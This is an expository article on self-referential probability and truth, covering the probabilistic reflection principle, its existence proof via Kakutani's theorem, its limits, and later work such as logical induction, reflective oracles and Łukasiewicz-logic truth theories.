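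A similar problem arises for belief. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), an agent ends up believing a contradiction if its beliefs obey Löb's theorem and it believes that they are consistent. One could avoid this by using a language without self-referential sentences, but the paper argues that such a language is unsuitable for modelling human-like agents.

Yudkowsky announced the probabilistic approach in March 2013 in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. One reader objected that most AI systems capable of human-level intelligence would probably not depend on formal proof. A defender agreed that the work applied only to systems that reason formally, but thought the underlying question was more general. The goal is a formalism in which a reasoner can think "Everything I think is pretty likely to be true" while the ordinary results of logic still hold.

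### Probability instead of gaps

Christiano brought the idea to the week-long workshop, where the four spent their time proving that one version after another could not work. According to Yudkowsky, a day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that looked as if it might work. Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, circulated as an early draft, last updated on April 2, 2013, according to MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013). Christiano presented the result at Harvard that October. No journal seems to have published the paper.

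According to the passage of the paper reprinted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, Kripke's approach leaves too much undefined. The language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and nothing limits how many sentences are. Many statements that a reasoner would want to make about itself are undefined, including some that are not paradoxical. For example, "No sentence is both true and not true" is undefined under the strong Kleene rules because it covers the liar sentence, so a reasoner that used Kripke's truth predicate to describe its own beliefs could not assert it.

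A probability between 0 and 1 is more informative than "undefined". The paper also points out that we already have to assign probabilities to most meaningful claims, so giving some logical sentences intermediate probabilities has little downside.

### Coherent assignments

Let ℙ assign a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence of a language. ℙ is coherent if there is a probability distribution over models, the complete ways of making the language's sentences true or false, such that ℙ(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true. It follows that:

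- ℙ(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth.
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(ψ) if φ and ψ are logically equivalent.
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ), for all φ and ψ.

Coherence rules out giving probability 1 to whatever a theory proves, 0 to whatever it refutes, and 0.5 to everything else. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave a counterexample from set theory. The standard axioms without the axiom of choice cannot settle whether that axiom is true. Even if we add it, they cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. The axioms therefore leave three possibilities open: the axiom of choice is false, it is true and the continuum hypothesis is false, or both are true. The rule gives each of these probability 0.5, for a total of 1.5, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities cannot add up to more than 1.

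The three conditions above are also enough to guarantee coherence. We can show this by building a theory at random from a list of all the sentences in the language. At each step, we add the next sentence with the probability that ℙ assigns it conditional on everything added so far, and otherwise add its negation. This produces a consistent theory that contains each sentence or its negation, and the probability that it contains φ is ℙ(φ). Every consistent theory has a model, so the procedure gives a probability distribution over models.

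The draft left out the condition about equivalent sentences. Readers of Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* found that they could not derive even ℙ(p and q) = ℙ(q and p) from the conditions the draft listed. Adding the missing condition repairs the proof.

We now fix a base theory T, such as arithmetic, and consider only coherent assignments ℙ that give probability 1 to everything T proves. To let the language describe ℙ, we add a symbol P, so that P(‘φ’) expresses the probability of φ within the language. Nothing so far requires P to match ℙ, so a coherent assignment could have ℙ(φ) = 1 and still give probability 0 to the sentence "P(‘φ’) = 1". A reasoner with such an assignment would be certain of φ and also certain that it was not certain of φ.

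### Why exact self-knowledge is impossible

The obvious way to connect P with ℙ is a two-way reflection principle. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b:

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P(‘φ’) < b) = 1.

This would make the reasoner certain of every true statement of this form about its own probabilities, and of no false ones. But no coherent probability assignment satisfies the principle. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to "P(‘G’) < 1".

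- Suppose ℙ(G) < 1. Then −1 < ℙ(G) < 1, so by reflection the reasoner is certain that −1 < P(‘G’) < 1. This implies G, so ℙ(G) = 1, a contradiction.
- Suppose ℙ(G) = 1. Then the reasoner is certain that P(‘G’) < 1. Since −1 < ℙ(G) < 2, it is also certain that P(‘G’) is above −1. By the right-to-left direction of the principle, ℙ(G) < 1, a contradiction.

The paper therefore keeps only the left-to-right direction:

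If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(‘φ’) < b) = 1.

With this reflection principle, the argument about G gives ℙ(G) = 1 without a contradiction. The reasoner is certain of G, so it is certain that its probability for G is less than 1, which is false. But it is also certain that this probability is greater than 0.99, 0.999 and every other rational number below 1, so its error is smaller than any positive rational number.

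*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) contains a related result about the principle that anyone who is certain of φ is also certain of being certain of φ. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If you are certain of λ, the principle makes you certain that you are certain of it, and therefore certain that λ is false. So you cannot be certain of λ. That is what λ states, so we have proved λ. If you are certain of whatever the theory proves, you must also be certain of λ, which is a contradiction. A theory that contains the principle as an axiom, along with the paper's minimal rules for probability, is therefore inconsistent. This leaves open whether the principle holds in some models of those rules.

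The one-way principle implies a converse, but with ≤ in place of <:

If ℙ(a ≤ P(‘φ’) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

To derive the converse, suppose that ℙ(φ) were below a. By reflection, the reasoner would be certain that P(‘φ’) < a, so it would assign probability 0 to "a ≤ P(‘φ’) ≤ b". The same argument applies if ℙ(φ) is above b. The converse is surprisingly strong because it requires only that the reasoner assign this statement a positive probability. If the reasoner assigns even a one-in-a-million probability to the claim that its probability for φ is between 0.4 and 0.6, inclusive, then the claim is true.

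### "You give this sentence a probability below 30%"

Yudkowsky illustrated the construction with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you give it 29%, it is true, and you should have been certain of it. If you give it 30% or more, it is false. Formally, H is a sentence equivalent to "P(‘H’) < 0.3".

- If ℙ(H) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that P(‘H’) < 0.3. This is H, so ℙ(H) would be 1.
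- If ℙ(H) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that P(‘H’) > 0.3. This contradicts H, so ℙ(H) would be 0.

The only possibility left is that ℙ(H) is exactly 0.3. The reflection principle then makes the reasoner certain that P(‘H’) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any narrower interval around 0.3 with rational endpoints. But it does not make the reasoner certain that P(‘H’) is exactly 0.3, or determine which side of 0.3 it lies on. Since H is equivalent to "P(‘H’) < 0.3", the reasoner gives that statement probability 0.3 too. So it gives a 30% chance to P(‘H’) being very slightly below 0.3, and a 70% chance to P(‘H’) being 0.3 or very slightly more.

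The same reasoning works for any threshold above 0 and up to 1. If the threshold is 0.5, the sentence must have probability 0.5, so the reflection principle can't hold for an assignment that uses only the values 0 and 1.

Quinn Maurmann's *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) considers the matching truth-teller, a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is above some threshold *a* between 0 and 1. Under the reflection principle, this sentence can only have probability 0, *a* or 1, and Maurmann found no way to narrow these down. In Kripke's theory, too, the truth-teller can consistently be true, false or undefined.

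### Why such an assignment exists

The paper proves that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences at once, which working out probabilities for individual sentences does not show. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to show that games have equilibria.

Let 𝒜 be the set of all coherent assignments for the extended language that give probability 1 to T. We can think of each assignment as a point with infinitely many coordinates, one for each sentence, all between 0 and 1. A sequence of assignments approaches a limit if the probability of each sentence does. The set has three properties that the proof needs:

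- 𝒜 is not empty, because T is consistent and so has a model, and we can give that model all the probability.
- 𝒜 is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two assignments in 𝒜 is also in 𝒜. We get the average by mixing the two distributions over models.
- 𝒜 is compact, so every sequence of assignments in it has a subsequence that approaches a limit in 𝒜. Such a subsequence exists because all the coordinates are between 0 and 1, and the limit is coherent because the conditions for coherence are equations, which still hold in the limit.

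The reflection statements of an assignment ℙ are the sentences "a < P(‘φ’) < b" for which ℙ(φ) is between a and b. Together they describe ℙ to within any positive real margin. Let f(ℙ) be the set of assignments in 𝒜 that give probability 1 to all of ℙ's reflection statements. An assignment in f(ℙ) describes ℙ correctly, but its own values may be quite different. We want an assignment ℙ that describes itself correctly, meaning that ℙ belongs to f(ℙ).

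For the sentence H from the 30% example, f works like this:

| If ℙ(H) is | an assignment in f(ℙ) can give H |
|---|---|
| below 0.3 | only probability 1 |
| exactly 0.3 | any probability from 0 to 1 |
| above 0.3 | only probability 0 |

The graph of this is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical line at 0.3 down to height 0, and then a horizontal line at height 0. The points where input and output are equal form a diagonal, and the graph crosses it on the vertical line, at 0.3. Without the vertical line, the graph would jump over the diagonal and there would be no fixed point. This reminded one reader of connecting an electronic NOT gate's output back to its input. He had suspected it might switch between 0 and 1, but it settled at a voltage in between.

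Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the sets f(ℙ) are non-empty and convex and f has a closed graph.

- f(ℙ) is not empty. Take a model of T, interpret P(‘φ’) in it as the number ℙ(φ) for every φ, and give this model all the probability. This works because P is a new symbol that does not occur in the axioms of T.
- f(ℙ) is convex. If two assignments both give probability 1 to a reflection statement, so does any weighted average of them.
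- The graph is closed. Suppose the assignments ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ... approach ℙ, the assignments ℚ₁, ℚ₂, ... approach ℚ, and each ℚₙ is in f(ℙₙ). We need to show that ℚ is in f(ℙ). If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙₙ(φ) is also between a and b once n is large enough. From then on, each ℚₙ gives probability 1 to "a < P(‘φ’) < b", so ℚ does too.

The argument for the closed graph depends on the strict inequalities. If the principle used ≤ instead, ℙ(φ) could equal a while every ℙₙ(φ) was slightly below a, and then we could conclude nothing about ℚ.

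Kakutani's original theorem covers only finite-dimensional spaces, so the proof needs a later extension to infinite-dimensional ones. The extension implies that some assignment ℙ belongs to f(ℙ). This ℙ is coherent, gives probability 1 to T, and satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence, including sentences that contain P. The proof shows that ℙ exists but gives no way to compute it.

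An early draft stated the theorem only for sentences that do not contain P. That version is trivial because assignments using only 0 and 1 satisfy it. A reader pointed this out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. The proof already covered all sentences, so the team only had to correct the theorem's statement.

### Is the one-way principle too weak?

Abram Demski, commenting on the announcement, worried that the one-way arrow offered nothing new. He thought the reflection principle looked like capture, the step from A to True(‘A’). Theories that keep capture for every sentence already exist, and they usually lead to gluts. They are usually judged by how much they can recover of release, the step from True(‘A’) to A, and the draft had not addressed this. Demski also asked what would prevent a trivial solution in which every statement of the form "a < P(‘φ’) < b" had probability 1.

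Christiano answered that a coherent assignment cannot give probability 1 both to "P(‘φ’) < a" and to "P(‘φ’) > a", because P(‘φ’) stands for a single number. The converse with ≤ already provides a version of release. The reasoner can make arbitrarily precise statements about its probabilities, but not exact ones. Christiano would have preferred exact statements too, but he considered this a modest limitation and added that he never relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers when he writes code.

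Demski then tried to derive a converse with strict inequalities: if the reasoner is certain that its probability for φ is strictly between a and b, then the probability is in fact strictly between them. This fails when the probability is exactly a or b. For example, the reasoner is certain that P(‘G’) < 1 for the sentence G, although ℙ(G) = 1. The exchange ended in agreement that the theory has a kind of glut, but an infinitesimal one. The reasoner accepts slightly too many statements with < and slightly too few with ≤.

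This answers most of the objection. In a glut theory, a sentence and its negation can both be fully true, whereas here their probabilities always add up to 1 and the reasoner's errors about itself are infinitesimal. Another commenter asked whether a better principle was possible, perhaps one with ≤ in both directions. The 30% sentence H rules out the version with ≤. The closed intervals from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 0.4 both contain 0.3, so the reasoner would be certain that P(‘H’) is in both, and therefore that it is exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that H is false, although ℙ(H) = 0.3.

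### Why Löb's argument does not apply

The converse with ≤ looks a lot like the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out. Under it, if the reasoner gives any positive probability to "P(‘φ’) ≥ 0.9", then ℙ(φ) is at least 0.9. Maurmann tried to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, but found that the argument fails just before the end.

Take any sentence A, such as "Santa Claus exists", and let C be equivalent to "if P(‘C’) > 0, then P(‘A’) = 1".

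1. Suppose ℙ(C) > 0. By reflection, the reasoner is certain that P(‘C’) > 0.
2. So it gives positive probability to C and "P(‘C’) > 0" together, and therefore to "P(‘A’) = 1", which follows from them.
3. By the converse with ≤, ℙ(A) = 1.
4. So if ℙ(C) > 0, then ℙ(A) = 1.

Line 4 is what C states, with ℙ in place of P. In Löb's proof, the theory could now conclude C, and A would follow. Here the reasoner would need to be certain of C. Line 4 amounts to "ℙ(C) = 0 or ℙ(A) = 1", and reflection only works for strict inequalities, so it doesn't provide that certainty. If the reasoner is less than certain that Santa Claus exists, line 4 implies that ℙ(C) = 0, so the reasoner rejects C even though what C states is true of its actual probabilities.

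Changing the thresholds does not fix the argument. Line 1 needs the "if" part of C to be a strict inequality, such as "P(‘C’) > 0.1". But we could reflect line 4 only if the negation of that part were also strict, and the negation, "P(‘C’) ≤ 0.1", is not.

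## What does the probabilistic construction leave unsolved, and what has been built since?

The existence proof shows that an assignment ℙ can satisfy the reflection principle. However, a coherent reasoner whose ℙ satisfies the principle is certain that ℙ does not satisfy it.

### The reasoner denies that it is reflective

The reasoner can express the claim that P is coherent over the base theory T and satisfies the reflection principle. We can use the earlier sentence G, which is equivalent to "P(‘G’) < 1" and has ℙ(G) = 1, to find what probability the reasoner gives this claim.

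1. The argument that gave ℙ(G) = 1 used only coherence and reflection, so T can repeat it for P. T therefore proves that if P is coherent and reflective, then P(‘G’) = 1.
2. If P(‘G’) = 1, then G is false.
3. So T proves that if P is coherent and reflective, then G is false.
4. The reasoner is certain of G, so it gives probability 0 to P being coherent and reflective.

The 30% sentence H, which is equivalent to "P(‘H’) < 0.3", illustrates the failure. The reasoner gives a 30% chance to P(‘H’) being very slightly below 0.3. In that case, reflection requires P to assign probability 1 to "P(‘H’) < 0.3", and therefore to H, but H has a probability of only about 0.3.

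According to *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, Christiano listed as an open question whether a weaker principle would let a reasoner be both reflective and confident that it is. One candidate is that the reasoner's expectation of a quantity should equal its expectation of its own expectation of that quantity. This principle covers only quantities that vary continuously with the reasoner's probabilities, so it excludes G and H, whose truth values jump at a threshold. According to its title, a follow-up post from December 2015 shows that there are distributions that are "expectation-reflective and know it".

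### Why the probability falls on nonstandard models

Benya Fallenstein proved that every coherent, reflective assignment gives probability 0 to the standard models of arithmetic, in which the natural numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The reasoner is certain that P(‘G’) < 1 and, for every ordinary number n, that P(‘G’) > 1 − 1/n. So for each of these statements, the models in which it fails have total probability 0. Probability distributions are normally countably additive, so if each set in an infinite list has probability 0, their union does too. Therefore, with probability 1, all the statements are true in the same model. In such a model, 1 − P(‘G’) is positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n, and a standard model contains no such number.

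This problem can be confined to statements about P and need not affect the reasoner's beliefs about ordinary arithmetic. The existence proof requires only that T be consistent, so T could contain every true sentence of arithmetic, and ℙ would then give all of them probability 1.

Giving up countable additivity also avoids the result. Let T be the set of sentences true in all standard models, take a reflective ℙ over T, and assign measure ℙ(φ) to the set of standard models in which φ is true. This is well defined because if two sentences are true in the same standard models, T proves them equivalent, so ℙ gives them the same probability. The measure is finitely additive and satisfies the reflection principle, but it is not countably additive. In every standard model where G is true, P(‘G’) is at most 1 − 1/n for some n. For each n, the set of models where G is true and P(‘G’) is at most 1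 − 1/n has measure 0, yet the union of these sets has measure 1. Similarly, in a lottery over all the natural numbers, each number could have probability 0 of winning even though some number is certain to win.

Vann McGee had found a similar problem with truth in 1985. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves that 0 has some property, that 1 has it, that 2 has it, and so on, but also proves that some number lacks it. Such a theory may be consistent, but it cannot be true of the standard numbers. McGee's result covers any classical theory that contains arithmetic and meets four conditions:

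- If the theory proves A, it proves True(‘A’).
- If "if A, then B" and A are both true, so is B.
- A sentence and its negation are never both true.
- If A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true, then so is "A(n) for every n".

Let W be a sentence equivalent to "At least one of W₁, W₂, W₃, ... fails", where W₁ is True(‘W’), W₂ is True(‘W₁’), and so on. Suppose W is false, so that W₁, W₂, W₃ and the rest all hold. W₂, W₃ and the rest state that W₁, W₂ and so on are true, so by the fourth condition it is true that they all hold, which means that the negation of W is true. But W₁ states that W is true, and the third condition rules out a sentence and its negation both being true. The theory therefore proves W. By the first condition it also proves W₁, W₂, W₃ and so on, although W states that at least one of them fails.

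Cezary Cieśliński, Leon Horsten and Hannes Leitgeb found the same division for probability in *Axioms for typefree subjective probability*, where "typefree" means that the probability predicate applies to sentences that contain it. An adaptation of McGee's argument shows that their countably additive axioms are ω-inconsistent, though consistent, and they consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency". Their finitely additive axioms can be true of the standard natural numbers. They take this as a reason to prefer finite additivity, which some probability theorists already favoured on other grounds.

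### Computing a reflective assignment

No program can compute a coherent assignment over arithmetic, whether or not the assignment is reflective. If a program could compute every ℙ(φ) to any desired precision, we could run it on φ until it ruled out either ℙ(φ) = 0 or ℙ(φ) = 1. Provable sentences have probability 1 and refutable ones have probability 0, so this would separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

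At best, the assignment can be limit-computable, meaning that a program makes successive guesses that converge to the right probabilities, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents such an assignment, found by Sam Eisenstat and the post's author. It answers Christiano's question of whether a formula of arithmetic can define an assignment that is reflective about that very formula, rather than about a new symbol P.

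The original existence proof relied on P being new, so that T could not prove anything about its values. If a formula takes the place of P, T might prove that the formula gives some sentence probability 0.7. T would then contradict the reflection statements of any assignment that gives the sentence 0.2, and the fixed-point argument would break down. The post's solution is to define the assignment so that T cannot prove much about it:

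1. Search for a proof in T that the assignment does not have some particular finite pattern of values. If the search finds one, adopt that pattern.
2. If there is no such proof, output a reflective fixed point.

If T proved that the assignment lacked some finite pattern, the assignment would then have that pattern, and T would have proved something false. So if T is sound, it cannot rule out any finite pattern, and the fixed-point argument works again. No program can decide in general whether the search in step 1 will succeed, but a program can guess that it will fail and correct the guess if it finds a proof. A similar method handles step 2.

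The post concedes that this weakens the main use such an assignment might have in an agent, because T can prove very little about how the agent will reason. One commenter was not worried, arguing that a reasoner without firm false beliefs about itself could still learn about itself by observation.

### Taking 5 instead of 10

An agent with accurate beliefs about its own probabilities can still make bad decisions. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* proposed a test case in which an agent chooses between two actions. The case uses a sentence E equivalent to "P(‘E’) < 0.1", so that ℙ(E) = 0.1.

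| Action | Payoff if E is true | Payoff if E is false | Expected payoff if E has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent rates each action by the payoff it expects given that it takes that action. It should choose A, but it can satisfy the reflection principle and still choose B. Suppose it is certain that it will take B, and that P gives "the agent takes A" an infinitesimal probability and "E is true and the agent takes A" more than half of that infinitesimal. The probability of E given that the agent takes A is then above 0.5, so A has an expected payoff below 5. The agent therefore takes B, as it was certain it would.

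The reflection principle allows this because it fixes P only to within rational margins. The correct probability is 0 for both "the agent takes A" and "E is true and the agent takes A", and any infinitesimal is within every rational margin of 0. But the agent's decision depends on the ratio of the two infinitesimals, which the principle does not determine.

Another reader, who had run into similar problems, tentatively concluded that the principle was too weak for this kind of agent, but saw a difficulty in strengthening it. A stronger version might also require the agent's beliefs to satisfy reflection on the assumption that it takes A. If A were the worse action, the agent would then have to accurately imagine a world in which it takes A even though A is not the best choice, which contradicts how it chooses. The reader suggested calculating the expected payoff of each action directly, without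 conditioning on taking it. In the example, this gives A its correct value of 9. Agents that choose this way in a game would reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

### The Löbian obstacle remains

Yudkowsky said in his announcement that the new principle had not resolved the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would require a computable version of the principle and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. The limit-computable assignment does not meet the first requirement, because an agent has to act at a definite time and cannot tell how accurate its current guesses are.

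A result in *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* suggests that replacing truth with probability is not enough. Suppose that a system S contains the paper's finitely additive axioms and proves that whatever S proves has probability 1, though not that it is true. S also proves that "1 = 0" has probability 0, so it can prove that "1 = 0" is not provable in S, which means that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S would then be inconsistent.

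The reflective ℙ avoids this because T does not prove that P gives probability 1 to everything T proves, even though ℙ does. The paper leaves open whether a system could consistently prove the weaker statement that each sentence has probability 1 *given* that the system proves it.

### Logical induction

In 2016, MIRI researchers published logical induction, which produces probabilities that a computer can calculate at every step. These probabilities become coherent only in the limit.

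Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the market sets new prices every day as a theorem prover settles more sentences. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient program that trades these shares can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

Fix a number p between 0 and 1, and for each day n, let Lₙ be the sentence "The price of Lₙ on day n is below p". If the price were well below p, Lₙ would be true, and a trader could buy shares worth $1 each for less than p dollars. If the price were well above p, Lₙ would be false, and a trader could profit by selling worthless shares. If the price were clearly off on enough days, a trader who did this each time would make unlimited profits. So the price of Lₙ on day n converges to p as n increases.

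Suitable prices exist because the traders' orders must depend continuously on the price. A trader has to reduce its orders gradually as the price approaches p, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying just below p to selling at p. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees prices at which the traders cannot gain, much as Kakutani's theorem guaranteed a reflective ℙ.

Logical induction needs no infinitesimals. Each day's prices come from a computation that finishes, so the theorem prover eventually proves or disproves Lₙ, and its price goes to 0 or 1. The uncertainty lasts only while the market is still setting the price that Lₙ describes. The market's errors about its own prices are ordinary positive numbers that shrink over time, though with no useful guarantee about how fast. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice.

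### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 for agents that reason about one another. If two players each try to predict the other by running the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes. They can instead consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "Does this program output α with probability greater than p?", where the program may use random numbers and consult the same oracle. If the program always produces an output, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is greater than p and no when it is less, but may answer at random when the two are equal.

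The oracle avoids a contradiction on the obvious liar program because it can sometimes answer at random. The program asks whether it will output α with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs α if the answer is no and β if it is yes. If the oracle said yes more than half the time, the program would output α less than half the time, so the oracle should always say no. If it said yes less than half the time, the program would output α more than half the time, so the oracle should always say yes. The oracle must therefore say yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs α with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

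*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses these oracles to solve a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A player who learns by updating beliefs about the other players' strategies has to give their actual strategies positive probability from the start. But if all the players respond optimally to their beliefs, their strategies may be too complicated to be among those they considered. The set of strategies that programs can carry out with a reflective oracle avoids this problem because it includes every computable strategy and the optimal responses to beliefs about strategies in the set.

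The original existence proof for reflective oracles gave no way to compute them. A 2016 paper found a limit-computable one for programs with two possible outputs, and Wyeth and colleagues extended this to any finite number of outputs. They also showed that limit-computable players can learn to respond approximately optimally to one another in any computable game, even if they do not know its rules in advance, and constructed an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own policy and uses predictions of its own behaviour instead of planning ahead.

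Reflective oracles give exact probabilities where ℙ needed infinitesimals, but they answer only questions about what programs output, not questions about arbitrary sentences. If a program searches forever for a counterexample to some conjecture, the oracle may give any consistent answers about its output, so those answers don't show whether the conjecture is true.

### Ranges of probability and the limits of introspection

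In 2015 the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore applied Kripke's construction from the theory of truth to self-referential probability. Her semantics starts from a collection of possible situations with probabilities attached, and assigns truth values in each situation by stages. A sentence has probability at least r if the situations in which it is already true have a total probability of at least r. Sentences undefined in some situations may get only a range of probabilities, and a sentence like G, which is undefined in all of them, can have the whole range from 0 to 1. This is less informative than the reflective ℙ, which gives G probability 1, but it does not require nonstandard numbers.

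The finitely additive axioms of Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb keep single probabilities and classical logic, and the cost appears in what one can add to them. Besides the principle that anyone who is certain of φ is certain of being certain of it, they rule out a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought uncontroversial: if you learned that your probability for φ was *a*, your probability for φ given that information should be *a*. It applies whenever you give a positive probability to "P(‘φ’) = *a*". *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* derives a contradiction using G:

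1. Suppose "P(‘G’) = 1" has positive probability. By the principle, G has probability 1 given that P(‘G’) = 1. But if P(‘G’) = 1, then G is false, so this is impossible.
2. So "P(‘G’) = 1" has probability 0. It is equivalent to "not G", so P(‘G’) = 1.
3. We have now proved that P(‘G’) = 1. The axioms give probability 1 to whatever they prove, so "P(‘G’) = 1" has probability 1, which contradicts line 2.

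Campbell-Moore proved a similar result for a version of the principle that uses intervals instead of exact values. She argues for restating introspection principles with a truth predicate, so that they apply only if it is *true* that φ has the probability in question. This is not true for undefined sentences, so the paradoxes do not arise.

But the converse of the first principle, that anyone who is certain of being certain of φ is certain of φ, is consistent with the axioms.

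### Truth values between the real numbers

*Infinitesimally False*, a recent essay by Abram Demski and a co-author, returns from probability to truth but keeps the numbers between 0 and 1. It uses a logic due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which a sentence can be true to any degree from 0 to 1:

- If A has value *v*, then "not A" has value 1 − *v*.
- "If A, then B" has value 1 if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its value is 1 minus the difference between them.
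- True(‘A’) has the same value as A.

Every instance of the T-schema therefore has value 1, which is impossible in Kripke's theory. The liar has value 1/2, since that is the only number equal to 1 minus itself. These values are not probabilities, because a coherent ℙ gives "L or not L" probability 1, while here the sentence has value 1/2 under the ordinary "or", which takes the larger of two values.

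The logic also has a strong "or", which adds the values of its parts up to a maximum of 1. A sentence S equivalent to "not (S or S)", with the strong "or", has value 1/3, because 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. For any finite collection of sentences without quantifiers such as "every" and "some", a fixed-point theorem guarantees a consistent set of values, because the operations are continuous. As a commenter pointed out, "This sentence has value exactly 0" would still be paradoxical, so the language must not be able to express it. The essay accepts this restriction as a real compromise, similar to the lack of exact self-knowledge in Christiano's construction.

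Quantifiers cause more serious trouble. Restall's *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic* (1995) proves that arithmetic in this logic becomes ω-inconsistent when given a truth predicate that obeys the T-schema, the same defect that McGee found in classical theories. The result rests on a sentence R that is equivalent to "For some *n*, the conjunction of *n* copies of R is not true". The conjunction is a strong "and", which adds up the amounts by which its parts fall short of 1. If R has value 1 − *d*, the conjunction of *n* copies has value 1 − *nd*, or 0 if that is negative.

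- If R has value 1, so does every conjunction of copies. None of them falls short of the truth at all, so R has value 0.
- If R has a value below 1, then *d* is positive, and enough copies bring the conjunction down to 0. That conjunction is completely false, so R has value 1.

Field had called the version of this theory without quantifiers in some ways the most successful he had considered, but rejected it because of Restall's result. *Infinitesimally False* argues that he rejected it too soon, and that adding infinitesimal differences between truth values solves the problem. It also limits "some" and "every" to numbers up to N, a nonstandard number larger than every ordinary one. The lowest value a conjunction of copies of R can have is then 1 − N*d*, so R has value N*d*. This has to equal 1 − *d*, so *d* = 1/(N + 1), and R is infinitesimally less than completely true.

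Demski's follow-up, *Market Truth*, tries to give N a concrete meaning by putting the truth predicate into a market like the one in logical induction. On day *n* the market contains only finitely many sentences, so N can be the ordinary number *n*. Łukasiewicz's "not" fits such a market well because someone who bets against a share and sets aside $1 as collateral holds $1 minus the share's value, as *Market Logic I* points out. Demski thinks the combination seems to work, but he is not sure he endorses it as a theory of truth.

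The repair may also bring back Tarski's hierarchy. If "every" covers only numbers up to N, the theory may not be able to describe more than N numbers, or even to name N. *Infinitesimally False* acknowledges that there might be an infinite series of theories with larger and larger values of N, each able to define truth for the theories with smaller N but not for itself.
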